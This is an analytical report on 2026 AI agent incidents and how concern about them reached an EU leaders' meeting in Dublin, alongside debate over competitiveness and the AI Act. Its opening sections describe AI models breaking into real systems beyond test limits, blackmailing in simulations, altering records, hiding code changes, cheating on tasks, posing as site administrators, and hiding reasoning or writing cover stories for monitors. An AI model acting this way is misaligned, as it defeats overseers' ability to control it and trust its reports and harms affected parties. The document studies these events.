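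Anthropic later blamed Claude's blackmail threats on internet texts that portray AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and said it had removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. In follow-up case studies, Anthropic described agents that still worked against their users by altering records, hiding a change to code, mislabelling a transcript or coaching a person standing in for somebody else.

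In an experiment more relevant to the Dublin discussion, Anthropic recreated parts of its own break-ins in simulation, including a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This difference suggests that the set-up alone does not explain the break-ins. However, the improvement may be smaller than it appears. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear what they would have done on the real internet.

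Figures from ordinary use are far lower. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's automated monitoring found that the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%.

| Situation | Model | What researchers counted | Rate | Source |
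|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated company, model under threat (2025) | Claude Opus 4 | Blackmail and similar misconduct | Up to 96% of scenarios | The Jerusalem Post |
| Simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution (2026) | Claude Mythos 5 | Severely harmful action | About 80% of runs | Anthropic |
| Simulated versions of the incidents (2026) | Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Harmful actions of the same kinds | About 30% of runs | Anthropic |
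| British hacking test with internet access (2026) | Claude Mythos 5 | Actions outside the exercise | 21% (9 of 43 runs) | Anthropic |
| Monitored use (2026) | Claude Mythos Preview | Getting around a restriction | Below 0.01% of completions | *Reckless Agentic Behavior* |

These numbers are consistent with one another. The high rates come from tests that put the model under pressure or left it no permitted way to succeed, while most everyday tasks offer little reason to break a rule. The units also differ, and an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one long task. If an agent got around a restriction in one completion in 10,000, and each task took 200 completions, it would get around a restriction in about 2% of its tasks.

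Cheating on hard tasks is more common. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), an automated summary of METR's Frontier Risk Report, says that 16% of the agents' successes on such tasks involved cheating. This is much milder than a break-in, but it is the habit the librarian's agent learned.

### Rare events in large numbers

A low rate can still produce many incidents, and ordinary testing can easily miss it. The following numbers are invented, as an illustration.

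Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something seriously unauthorised in any one task, and people give it 10 million tasks in a year. The expected number of such events is 100, and the actual number would usually be somewhere between 80 and 120.

Suppose the developer had run 1,000 tests before release and seen no such event. An agent with this rate would pass all 1,000 tests 99% of the time, but much worse agents would often pass too. If the chance of an event per run is *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The clean result therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3 in 1,000. An agent at that limit would cause about 30,000 events in 10 million tasks. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 clean runs.

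The calculation assumes that every task is equally risky, that no run affects another, that the tests resemble real use, and that somebody notices every event. Each assumption failed at least once in 2026. Impossible tasks were riskier than others. OpenAI's agents read one another's notes, so one agent's discovery raised the chance of an event in the others' runs. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and no number of clean runs on other exercises could have made up for that omission. Both companies overlooked events for weeks or months.

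A model may also behave differently when it seems to be being watched. Mythos 5 was more likely to say that its actions might have done harm when researchers told it that no one outside would see the answer. The calculation also counts all events equally, although a break-in at a hospital would be much more serious than a false tip in a spam folder.

### Low risk, for now

Safety researchers worry most about catastrophe, and the most useful outside opinion on that risk before the summit was METR's assessment of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which was published in August and covered the company's models up to 15 July. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. It also argued that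 safeguards would probably deal with much of the remaining risk. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

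METR's reviewers described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Anthropic described the impact of the website cases as minimal, but this does not settle how dangerous the models are, because it concerns harm that Claude had already done. METR was judging what the models might do. The two assessments are compatible, since a model that is not yet very capable will tend to do limited damage when it misbehaves. But if limited capability is the main reason the risk is low, that low risk is less reassuring about stronger models.

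Mills reported on 24 November, eleven days after the summit, that this was already happening. More than two dozen sources described debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI about unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some of the most advanced reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models.

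The sources are anonymous, nobody outside the companies can check what they saw, and "many employees" doesn't specify how many. Still, so many sources are hard to dismiss as a few disgruntled people, and their accounts don't conflict with METR's review, because it covered models that existed in July. In response, OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

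That reply matters because companies use unreleased models internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic staff heavily used an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, for coding and other agentic work. Withholding a model protects the public from its misuse, but an agent inside the company can still exceed its permissions, as OpenAI's research model did in July.

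### What outsiders cannot count

Nearly everything known about the incidents comes from the organisations whose agents or tests caused them, and these organisations decide what to publish. Moody describes a case that became public only in early September, although OpenAI had apparently known about it for months. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together. From 26 May, some of them posed as one of the site's administrators. Because the wiki was in German, it may have been a European site.

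Outside investigators see more than the public does, but they can't always publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. In a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

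Disclosure also depends on whether a company looks for incidents. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement. A company that has published nothing may have well-behaved agents, or it may never have checked. Ranking companies by their number of known incidents is therefore nearly worthless, and could penalize those that search hardest.

Calculating an incident rate requires the number of runs as well as the number of incidents, and outsiders often have only the second. Without the number of runs, a rise in reports could mean that agents are behaving worse, that people are using more of them, or that companies are checking more carefully. The British institute gave both numbers, as did Anthropic for its July search.

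## How did the concern reach the leaders' agenda?

On 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 22 political leaders published a joint appeal about frontier models, the most capable AI models of the time. The appeal came out as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, initiated it, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

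One sentence in the appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), directly concerns agents. The leaders wrote that they had recently seen capable AI systems get around test safeguards, exploit weaknesses and end up "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They named no company or incident, but they very likely meant those in reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute, which had all described agents doing roughly this. The sentence is the clearest written link between the incidents and the people who later met in Dublin.

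Besides the incidents, the leaders cited scientists and executives who feared that AI was developing faster than anyone could learn to manage its risks.

### What the Call for Control asked for

The signatories wanted AI companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. These measures would have done little to prevent the summer's break-ins, which happened during tests. Testing before release can reveal dangerous behaviour before it reaches the public, but the tests themselves must also be safe.

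It is also unclear who would make the testing mandatory. The leaders addressed this demand to companies, but a company can commit only itself to testing. Governments, including the signatories' own, would have to impose any legal duty.

The leaders asked governments and regional organisations, which include the EU, for common standards and shared reporting of serious safety incidents. They also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The demand for reporting fits the incidents better than the demand for testing, because companies had mostly decided for themselves what to disclose and when. Reporting would not have helped with incidents that nobody had noticed, such as the January break-in that Anthropic found in August.

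Finally, they asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, make it possible to verify that others were following them, and call governments together when AI models reached agreed levels of ability. This was the most ambitious and most tentative idea in the appeal, because governments could explore creating an institution for years without doing so.

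### Who signed and who did not

Eight EU countries were on the first list: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The signatories included German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Prime Ministers Pedro Sánchez of Spain, Rob Jetten of the Netherlands and Mette Frederiksen of Denmark. Von der Leyen also signed, as did Martin, less than eight weeks before he hosted the EU leaders in Dublin.

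Some of the signatories do not sit in the European Council. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, but only the prime minister, Petteri Orpo, has a seat. Latvia's president signed, but its prime minister has the seat. That leaves seven national leaders from the European Council, plus von der Leyen.

Nineteen EU countries were not on the list, including France, Italy and Poland, three of the five most populous. António Costa, who would set the Dublin agenda, was not on it either.

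France's absence attracted the most attention. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, published two days after the appeal, called it particularly visible in a coalition of mostly European countries. The French minister for AI had not commented by then. The article also warned against confusing a missing signature with opposition.

Outside the EU, the missing countries included the US and China, where most of the strongest models come from, as well as Britain, Japan and India. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. He evidently wasn't against international rules as such.

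The appeal remained open to other leaders, but it's unclear whether any more from the EU signed. Stanciuc counted 21 countries on 22 September, one more than on the Finnish list from the day before. That could be a late signature or a different way of counting. The Finnish president's page lists only the original 22 people, but it was last updated on the day of publication, so it would not include anyone who signed later.

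### Costa's speech in New York

Three days after the appeal, on 24 September, Costa spoke to the UN General Assembly. He called for a worldwide system for governing AI under UN auspices, according to *Κόστα*, a Greek-language report for the Cyprus News Agency (Κωστάκη, 2026). In its headline, he asks for responsible, transparent and regulated governance.

This is close to the institution that the Call for Control had proposed, but nothing public connects the two beyond their timing. AI was a common subject in New York that week, and the UN Security Council had held a meeting on it the day before Costa spoke. A European politician could also have recommended the UN without Stubb's appeal.

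The speech still shows that, seven weeks before Dublin, Costa was already presenting AI as a problem for international rules as well as for Europe's economy. It is unclear whether the break-ins had persuaded him of that.

### "Early warning shots"

Concern about rogue agents came up in Dublin on 14 October, at the International AI Summit. Ireland had planned the event around AI's role in the economy, not in response to rogue agents. The Department of Enterprise was already promoting it in March under the theme "Enabling AI to Power European Growth". It expected more than a thousand guests, and Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, was to be a keynote speaker. The organisers later reworded the theme but kept its economic focus.

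By the time the guests arrived, they had another subject to discuss. Anthropic had reported five days earlier that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police was in the news. The Irish Times led its report with the Google DeepMind co-founder's remark about "early warning shots" of the technology's potential for harm.

In discussions of AI safety, a warning shot is an event that does limited harm but reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. The co-founder was therefore predicting a larger danger as well as describing what had happened. Google DeepMind competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the co-founder may have taken some satisfaction in pointing to their troubles. But Google DeepMind also builds agents, so the warning about their potential for harm applies to its own products.

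Virkkunen said that hacking and "so-called rogue AI" undermine trust in the technology. This presumably worried her for economic reasons as well as safety ones, because her job includes getting Europeans to use more AI, and hospitals and banks that do not trust agents will not buy them.

Virkkunen's remark is good evidence that senior Commission officials knew about the incidents a month before the leaders met, but weaker evidence about the leaders' agenda. She has no seat in the European Council, and Costa does not work for the Commission.

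### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, had not signed the September appeal, but he launched his own on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a conference on international cooperation. He brought together about 50 people, some at the Élysée Palace in Paris and others by video. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a post that day, Macron wrote that AI was advancing very fast and added, in French, "we have already seen it: this involves real risks" to collective security. He didn't say what people had seen, though most readers would have known from that summer's events.

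The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, and four civil society groups gave their support. By the next day, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, bringing the total to nine countries, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch list has only nine companies. The Japanese company Sakana AI is missing, and the Dutch government gives no reason.

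The companies that signed included OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, the best-known victim of the break-ins. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, also signed, as did Mistral, whose chief executive was about to address the EU leaders in Dublin. Google and Meta did not sign. China did not sign either, and neither did the US, although Bessent was present.

All of the first six countries except France had also signed the Call for Control. France's own declaration links the two appeals by naming the Call among the efforts that "laid the groundwork", so France clearly had no deep objection to the Call. But only three EU countries signed in Paris, and the Commission did not. Germany, Spain and Ireland, which had all signed in September, are missing from both published lists.

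### What the signatories promised

The Paris Call is longer than the September appeal and says more about what companies should do. Its signatories made commitments in three areas.

They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus particularly on dangerous misuse, such as hacking, and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, so that readers could compare models, and to create a shared public collection of such material.

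They also accepted responsibility according to their role. Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to be able to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". That phrase fits the incidents much better than anything in the Call for Control, because OpenAI's agents were in training and evaluation when they got into Hugging Face. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is accountable when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

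The third area was information. The signatories saw value in sharing timely news of "serious cyber and AI control incidents" among companies, among governments and between the two. The declaration does not define an AI control incident, but the term would presumably include an agent exceeding its permissions. Governments offered confidential channels for whistleblowers.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, and it has a strong case. The text contains no deadline and no common limit on risk, such as an agreement to stop training a model that keeps leaving its test environment. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and presumably they will judge what is appropriate. On incident reporting, the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", not to create one. The promise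 to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise is firmer, but it means little in a country whose authorities have set none.

A company could therefore sign the Paris Call and change very little, which makes it a weak guarantee. The best argument for it is that it got the two companies behind most of the incidents to publicly accept, alongside several governments, that they should be able to shut down a model before anyone outside has used it. A reporter or a parliament can remind them of that later.

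The Paris Call could not have put safety on the Dublin agenda, because Costa had sent his invitation six days earlier. It could only affect what some leaders had in mind when they arrived.

### Did the incidents put safety on the agenda?

The incidents did not cause the Dublin meeting, and they probably did not make AI its theme. It is more likely that they helped to make safety a prominent part of the discussion, although the evidence for that is circumstantial. The order of events helps to separate these claims:

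| When | Steps towards the Dublin meeting | News about agents |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Costa discusses security for the European Council during Ireland's presidency | None of the 2026 incidents had happened |
| July 2026 | Semafor reports that EU leaders plan to discuss AI later in the year | OpenAI reports the Hugging Face break-in (21 July), Anthropic its first three cases (30 July) |
| August | No known step | The British institute reports its case (4 August) |
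| September | Several leaders sign the Call for Control (21 September); Costa speaks at the UN (24 September) | Anthropic reports a fourth break-in (9 September), OpenAI six further cases (16 September) |
| October | The press reports that AI will be the theme in Dublin (15 October) | Anthropic reports Claude's actions on real websites (9 October) |
| November | Costa sends his invitation (3 November); Macron launches the Paris Call (9 November) | The incidents remain in the news |

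Because Ireland held the EU presidency, an informal meeting there in the second half of 2026 was predictable. Costa told a press conference in Dublin in December 2025 that he had full confidence in Ireland to keep the European Council secure during the Irish presidency, according to The Irish Times' *European Council president makes a courtesy call as buzz about drones continues* (2025). He spoke a month before the first of the break-ins.

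The theme is harder to date. Costa likes to give informal meetings a single subject. In his invitation to the February retreat, *Informal EU leaders' retreat of 12 February 2026*, Costa (2026) recalled devoting an informal meeting to defence the year before and wrote that he wanted to give competitiveness the same political push. AI was an obvious candidate for another such meeting, even without the concern about rogue agents.

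Semafor's report shows that the plan to discuss AI existed by July. OpenAI did not disclose its break-in until 21 July, so even if the plan came afterwards, the leaders' staff had at most ten days to react, which seems fast for a body of 27 governments. A more general worry about safety could still have played some part, since news that Claude Mythos Preview had got out of a test environment came out in the spring. But the plan could just as well have been to discuss data centres as the dangers of AI.

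The plan became more definite in mid-October. *Неформальный саммит ЕС в Дублине посвятят ИИ, пишут СМИ* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, relayed a report by the publication Rapporteur that the Dublin meeting would deal with AI and its effects on the economy and society. The article gave the date as 12 November, one day too early, and said the leaders would discuss the EU's next seven-year budget at an extra summit on 26 November instead. The budget had apparently been competing for the leaders' time, and moving it left room for a day on AI. The news came one day after Virkkunen's remarks about rogue AI, but Rapporteur's report did not mention them, and officials had almost certainly settled the timetable before she spoke.

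Costa's letter of 3 November is the closest thing to an official explanation. According to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026), he gave the "rapid pace of AI development" as his reason for holding the discussion. None of the quoted passages mentions an incident, an agent or a break-in. The official summary published with the letter (Costa, 2026, *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*) refers only to a discussion of artificial intelligence. The Brussels Times added its own context that safety incidents had intensified calls for stronger oversight, which readers could easily mistake for Costa's reason.

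Costa's post on X the same evening listed competitiveness and AI sovereignty first, then international cooperation on AI governance. The part about governance is closer to his UN speech than to any incident report. Safety in a narrower sense entered the programme through Geoffrey Hinton. According to Xinhua, he was to join the leaders to discuss safety, cybersecurity, jobs and AI's wider effects on society. His invitation is also weak evidence that the incidents shaped the agenda, because he would have been a natural guest in a year with fewer of them.

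The case for some influence rests mainly on who signed the Call for Control. Seven of the national leaders in the European Council had signed the text, which was about AI systems breaking into real computers, and so had von der Leyen. The EU's treaties require Costa to prepare the European Council's work in cooperation with von der Leyen, as President of the Commission, and Martin was the host. Von der Leyen and Martin both had opportunities to ask for a discussion of safety, and both had publicly said they were worried. No published letter or minute shows that either did ask.

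## Why did competitiveness share the agenda with safety?

Competitiveness came first on the Dublin agenda and safety second. The day before the meeting, Carolan set out Costa's planned order. After presentations by Mensch and Hinton, the leaders would discuss competitiveness and AI sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign companies. Costa wanted them to consider how the EU could become a "leading and sovereign player" in the AI value chain, from chips and data centres to models and the products people use. They would then discuss AI's risks, safety and security, and how Europe could contribute to international cooperation on governing advanced AI.

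The two guests roughly matched the two parts, since Mensch sells European AI models and Hinton warns about AI in general.

Competitiveness was already an EU priority, so the leaders had reason to include it in a day of talks on AI even without an incident. The EU had declared 2026 its "Year of Competitiveness", and Ireland had made competitiveness one of the three themes of its presidency, with simpler regulation at the centre of its programme. In February Costa had told the leaders that strengthening the EU's single market was "an urgent strategic imperative".

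Combining the two subjects probably also made the meeting easier to hold. Most EU countries were not among the first signatories of the Call for Control, but every government wants a stronger economy. A leader who came to talk about data centres would also hear about safety. But the combination left less time for each subject, particularly once Ukraine was added to the agenda.

### How Europe depends on foreign AI

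A European Council steering note described Europe's reliance on overseas providers for computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe's AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026).

The Commission had given the European Parliament a similar account in June, and McNeil (2026) reported its main findings for the Associated Press in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. The EU's five biggest cloud providers are all American. Electricity, which AI data centres use in large amounts, can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the US and China. The Commission expected European businesses and public authorities to keep relying on American AI providers, and warned that this could expose their data to foreign governments and interrupt services.

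McNeil also cites a 2025 assessment by the US Federal Reserve, which put Europe far behind both rivals. China has an enormous supply of power for data centres, and the US attracts most of the private investment in AI. Mistral runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU, but it has not kept pace with OpenAI or with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

Some European leaders fear that foreigners could use this dependence against Europe. In an example from October, which did not involve AI models, Elon Musk's company SpaceX throttled Ukraine's drones. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said this had left civilians more exposed to Russian attack. Carolan notes that a planned European alternative to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, is not due until 2029.

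### The gigafactories and the money for them

The EU's most visible answer is the AI gigafactory, a very large EU-backed data centre for training and running AI models. The Commission promised to mobilise €200 billion for AI through its InvestAI programme, including €20 billion for gigafactories, according to Stanciuc. "Mobilise" here mostly means attracting private investment rather than spending EU money.

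On 30 July, the day Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins, the Commission invited companies to bid for up to seven gigafactories. Alina Maria Stan (2026) described the plan in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*. Each site would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips and roughly four times the power of the largest data centres now running in the EU. The EU already funds 19 smaller "AI factories" attached to its supercomputers. The seven new sites would more than double the EU's total computing power for AI, and companies could use them to train frontier models.

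By then the estimated cost was about €30 billion. The EU and its member states would pay about €10 billion, and the Commission hoped that private investors would add €20 billion. Only about €1 billion had been firmly committed, so the €10 billion that headlines said the EU was "offering" was still an intention.

*7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*, an article by Andrei Stan (2026) for the Romanian news site HotNews, reports that the Commission wants the AI gigafactories running by the middle of 2028. That is the first year of the EU's next long-term budget, which covers 2028 to 2034. Stanciuc reported that by November the plan had stalled because member states were fighting over how much of that budget should go to competitiveness. Much of the public money for the plan would presumably have to come from this budget, which nobody had yet agreed on. Private investors then also have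 good reason to wait, since the plan relies on public money to attract theirs.

The long-term budget limits EU spending for seven years. It needs the agreement of all 27 governments and the European Parliament's consent, so a single government can hold it up. The Cypriot presidency presented the first draft with figures on 10 June, and the leaders were due to discuss it the following week, according to Agence Europe's *MFF, competitiveness, Ukraine and Middle East on agenda for European Council*. More money for AI means less for something else, such as farming or poorer regions, unless governments pay in more, and the leaders could not settle that trade-off in Dublin.

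Even a fully funded programme would leave Europe dependent in one important way, because the chips will still come from American companies.

### What the entrepreneurs and scientists wanted

On 15 October, four weeks before the meeting, a group called The54 published an open letter to the 27 leaders, Costa and von der Leyen. The name stands for 27 entrepreneurs and 27 scientists, although the letter itself speaks of a coalition of 59. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026) has five priorities:

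1. **Simpler rules.** The EU should make binding cuts to its digital rulebook, let a company register once and work under one set of rules in every country, and treat employees' share options alike everywhere.
2. **Growth capital.** Pension funds and insurers should put more of Europeans' savings into growing companies, and governments should become major customers for European technology. Researchers and start-ups also need better access to data.
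3. **Investment in AI.** The 2028–2034 budget should contain a dedicated sum for AI, large enough to attract several times as much private money.
4. **New research institutions.** The EU and its member states should jointly fund elite AI institutes, so that researchers trained in Europe do not have to leave to do their best work.
5. **A strategy to compete.** Europe should no longer be content to regulate technologies that others invent.

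The letter was well timed for the budget talks. Its signatories warned that "what is not secured in this budget will not exist before 2035". This is a fair warning about EU funds, but slightly overstated, because national governments and private investors can spend at any time. The signatories also noted that American companies alone were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI infrastructure in 2026. €30 billion spread over several years is small by comparison.

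The signatories wrote that Europe "must always protect human safety and fundamental rights", but that this could not mean "burying our innovators in bureaucracy". They called the first Digital Omnibus a welcome start and asked for more.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus is a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and lawmakers later split it in two. The part on AI became law quickly and took effect on 27 July 2026. The other part would amend the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, along with laws on online privacy, cybersecurity and data sharing. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating it after the AI part took effect, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. In November 2026 it remained in the Irish presidency's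 programme.

The reason for the hurry was a deadline. On 2 August 2026 the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems were due to start applying. These are AI systems used in sensitive areas, such as recruitment, education and policing, or as safety parts of products such as medical devices and lifts. The Omnibus postponed those rules six days before the deadline:

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
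|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI tools for sexual images of real people without consent, or of child abuse | Not in the original law | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose AI model makers | 2 August 2025 | No change |

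The Omnibus also loosened some rules. Companies must now support their staff's knowledge of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. Some relief for small companies now extends to firms with up to about 750 employees. The Commission will write the requirements for AI in machinery into machinery law, so most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to such AI.

The last row of the table matters most for rogue agents, because the agents in the 2026 incidents ran on general-purpose models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, another law firm's summary, notes that the Omnibus does not suspend or delay the duties of the companies that make such models. One small change affects them. Under the text of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice for general-purpose models through a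 formal legal act, but companies can still rely on a code that has passed the Commission's assessment.

The Omnibus tightened supervision in one respect, by giving the Commission's AI Office sole charge, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These systems should include many agents.

Lawmakers also kept the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows the exemption unchanged. Most of the break-ins happened during testing, so this exemption may matter more for them than anything in the Omnibus.

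### The arguments over the Omnibus

Supporters had a strong practical argument for the delay. Companies were supposed to follow detailed technical standards to show that their high-risk systems met the law, but those standards did not exist. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Some countries had also not set up authorities to enforce the rules. A company could have spent a lot of money on compliance and then found that it had guessed wrong about what the law required.

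There was also a broader economic argument for the law. When the Council of the European Union gave its final approval on 29 June, Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister who spoke for the presidency, said greater legal certainty would help "innovation and growth to thrive". The Council linked the law to reports on Europe's economic weakness by two former Italian prime ministers, Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. It also cited EU leaders' 2024 call for a "simplification revolution".

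The critics disagree with one another. Some think the package as a whole favours business and weakens hard-won protections for human rights, as Carolan reports. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes almost the opposite complaint, that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU had only given itself more time. White & Case partly supported her view when it told clients that the delay "does not materially reduce the work required".

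Parliament passed the AI part on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). Parliament was less enthusiastic than the result suggests, since more than a quarter of the members who took part abstained.

Raposo's point about time looks right so far. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The new dates are fixed, so companies could face the same problem again in late 2027. For general-purpose models, the Commission had not yet requested standards and pointed companies to the code of practice instead.

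Parliament and the Council had both voted before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, so it would be unfair to accuse lawmakers of loosening the rules in spite of the break-ins. The postponed rules would probably not have prevented the incidents, because none of the agents involved was screening job applicants or doing other work that the law classifies as high-risk. But companies will use more agents for such work, and the rules are partly meant to deal with "unpredictable model behaviour", so the delay will matter if an agent exceeds its permissions while screening applicants in 2027.

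### Do safety and competitiveness conflict?

Politicians often describe their task as finding a balance. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, published eleven days before the summit, Philip Haynes, an emeritus professor of public policy, saw the Omnibus as part of a debate about how Europe should balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection. The word "balance" implies that more of one means less of the others, which is only sometimes true.

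Rules cost companies money, and the Omnibus itself describes the AI Act's burden as "heavier than expected". Legal costs weigh more on a start-up with ten employees than on a large American company that can spread them over hundreds of millions of users, and most European companies are small. The AI Act can therefore hurt European companies more, even though it applies equally to foreign companies that sell in the EU.

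However, regulation explains only part of Europe's weakness. Even if Parliament repealed the AI Act, electricity would still be expensive, most private investment would still go to the US, and the biggest cloud providers would still be American. Only the first of The54's priorities is mainly about rules, and much of it concerns company law and share options.

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to the most capable ones, and few European companies make them. The EU could therefore cut paperwork for a small firm that sells recruitment software and still be strict with the developers of frontier models, which is roughly what the Omnibus does.

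Some people go further and argue that safety helps growth, as Virkkunen's October remark about trust implied. A company whose agents reliably stay within their permissions should find customers. This is plausible, but European companies gain an advantage only if their agents behave better than their competitors' agents, and a lack of known incidents doesn't show that they do.

Others argue that Europe needs its own AI industry to control the technology at all. Suppose the librarian's booking agent runs on an American model that the Commission finds unsafe and restricts. The librarian can go back to the paper calendar, but a hospital or tax office that has reorganised its work around the model can't go back so easily, and it will press the Commission to back down. With a good European alternative, the Commission could restrict the model with less disruption, and its threats to do so would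 be more believable.

Owning the technology does not by itself make it safe, though. OpenAI's agents got into the company's own research cluster, and a European developer that trained frontier models in a gigafactory would face the same problem. The public funding would at least let the EU set conditions, such as live monitoring and test environments disconnected from the internet.

Competitiveness and safety conflict most seriously over speed, where the leaders could not get everything they wanted on both. Europe wants to catch up with an industry whose pace already worried OpenAI. A European company in a hurry, with less money than its rivals, would be tempted to save on the kind of monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic added only after their break-ins.

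The leaders also had a problem they could not solve soon through either safety or competitiveness policy. The companies behind the disclosed incidents are American, and European businesses and governments depend on American models. The EU's strongest means of pressure is to restrict access to its market, but that would hurt European customers too and could provoke President Trump, who has often attacked the EU's technology rules. Even if the gigafactories open on schedule, that will be about a year and a half after the Dublin meeting, and European companies will still have to train models good enough to replace the American ones.

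## What did the leaders hear, say and decide about safety?

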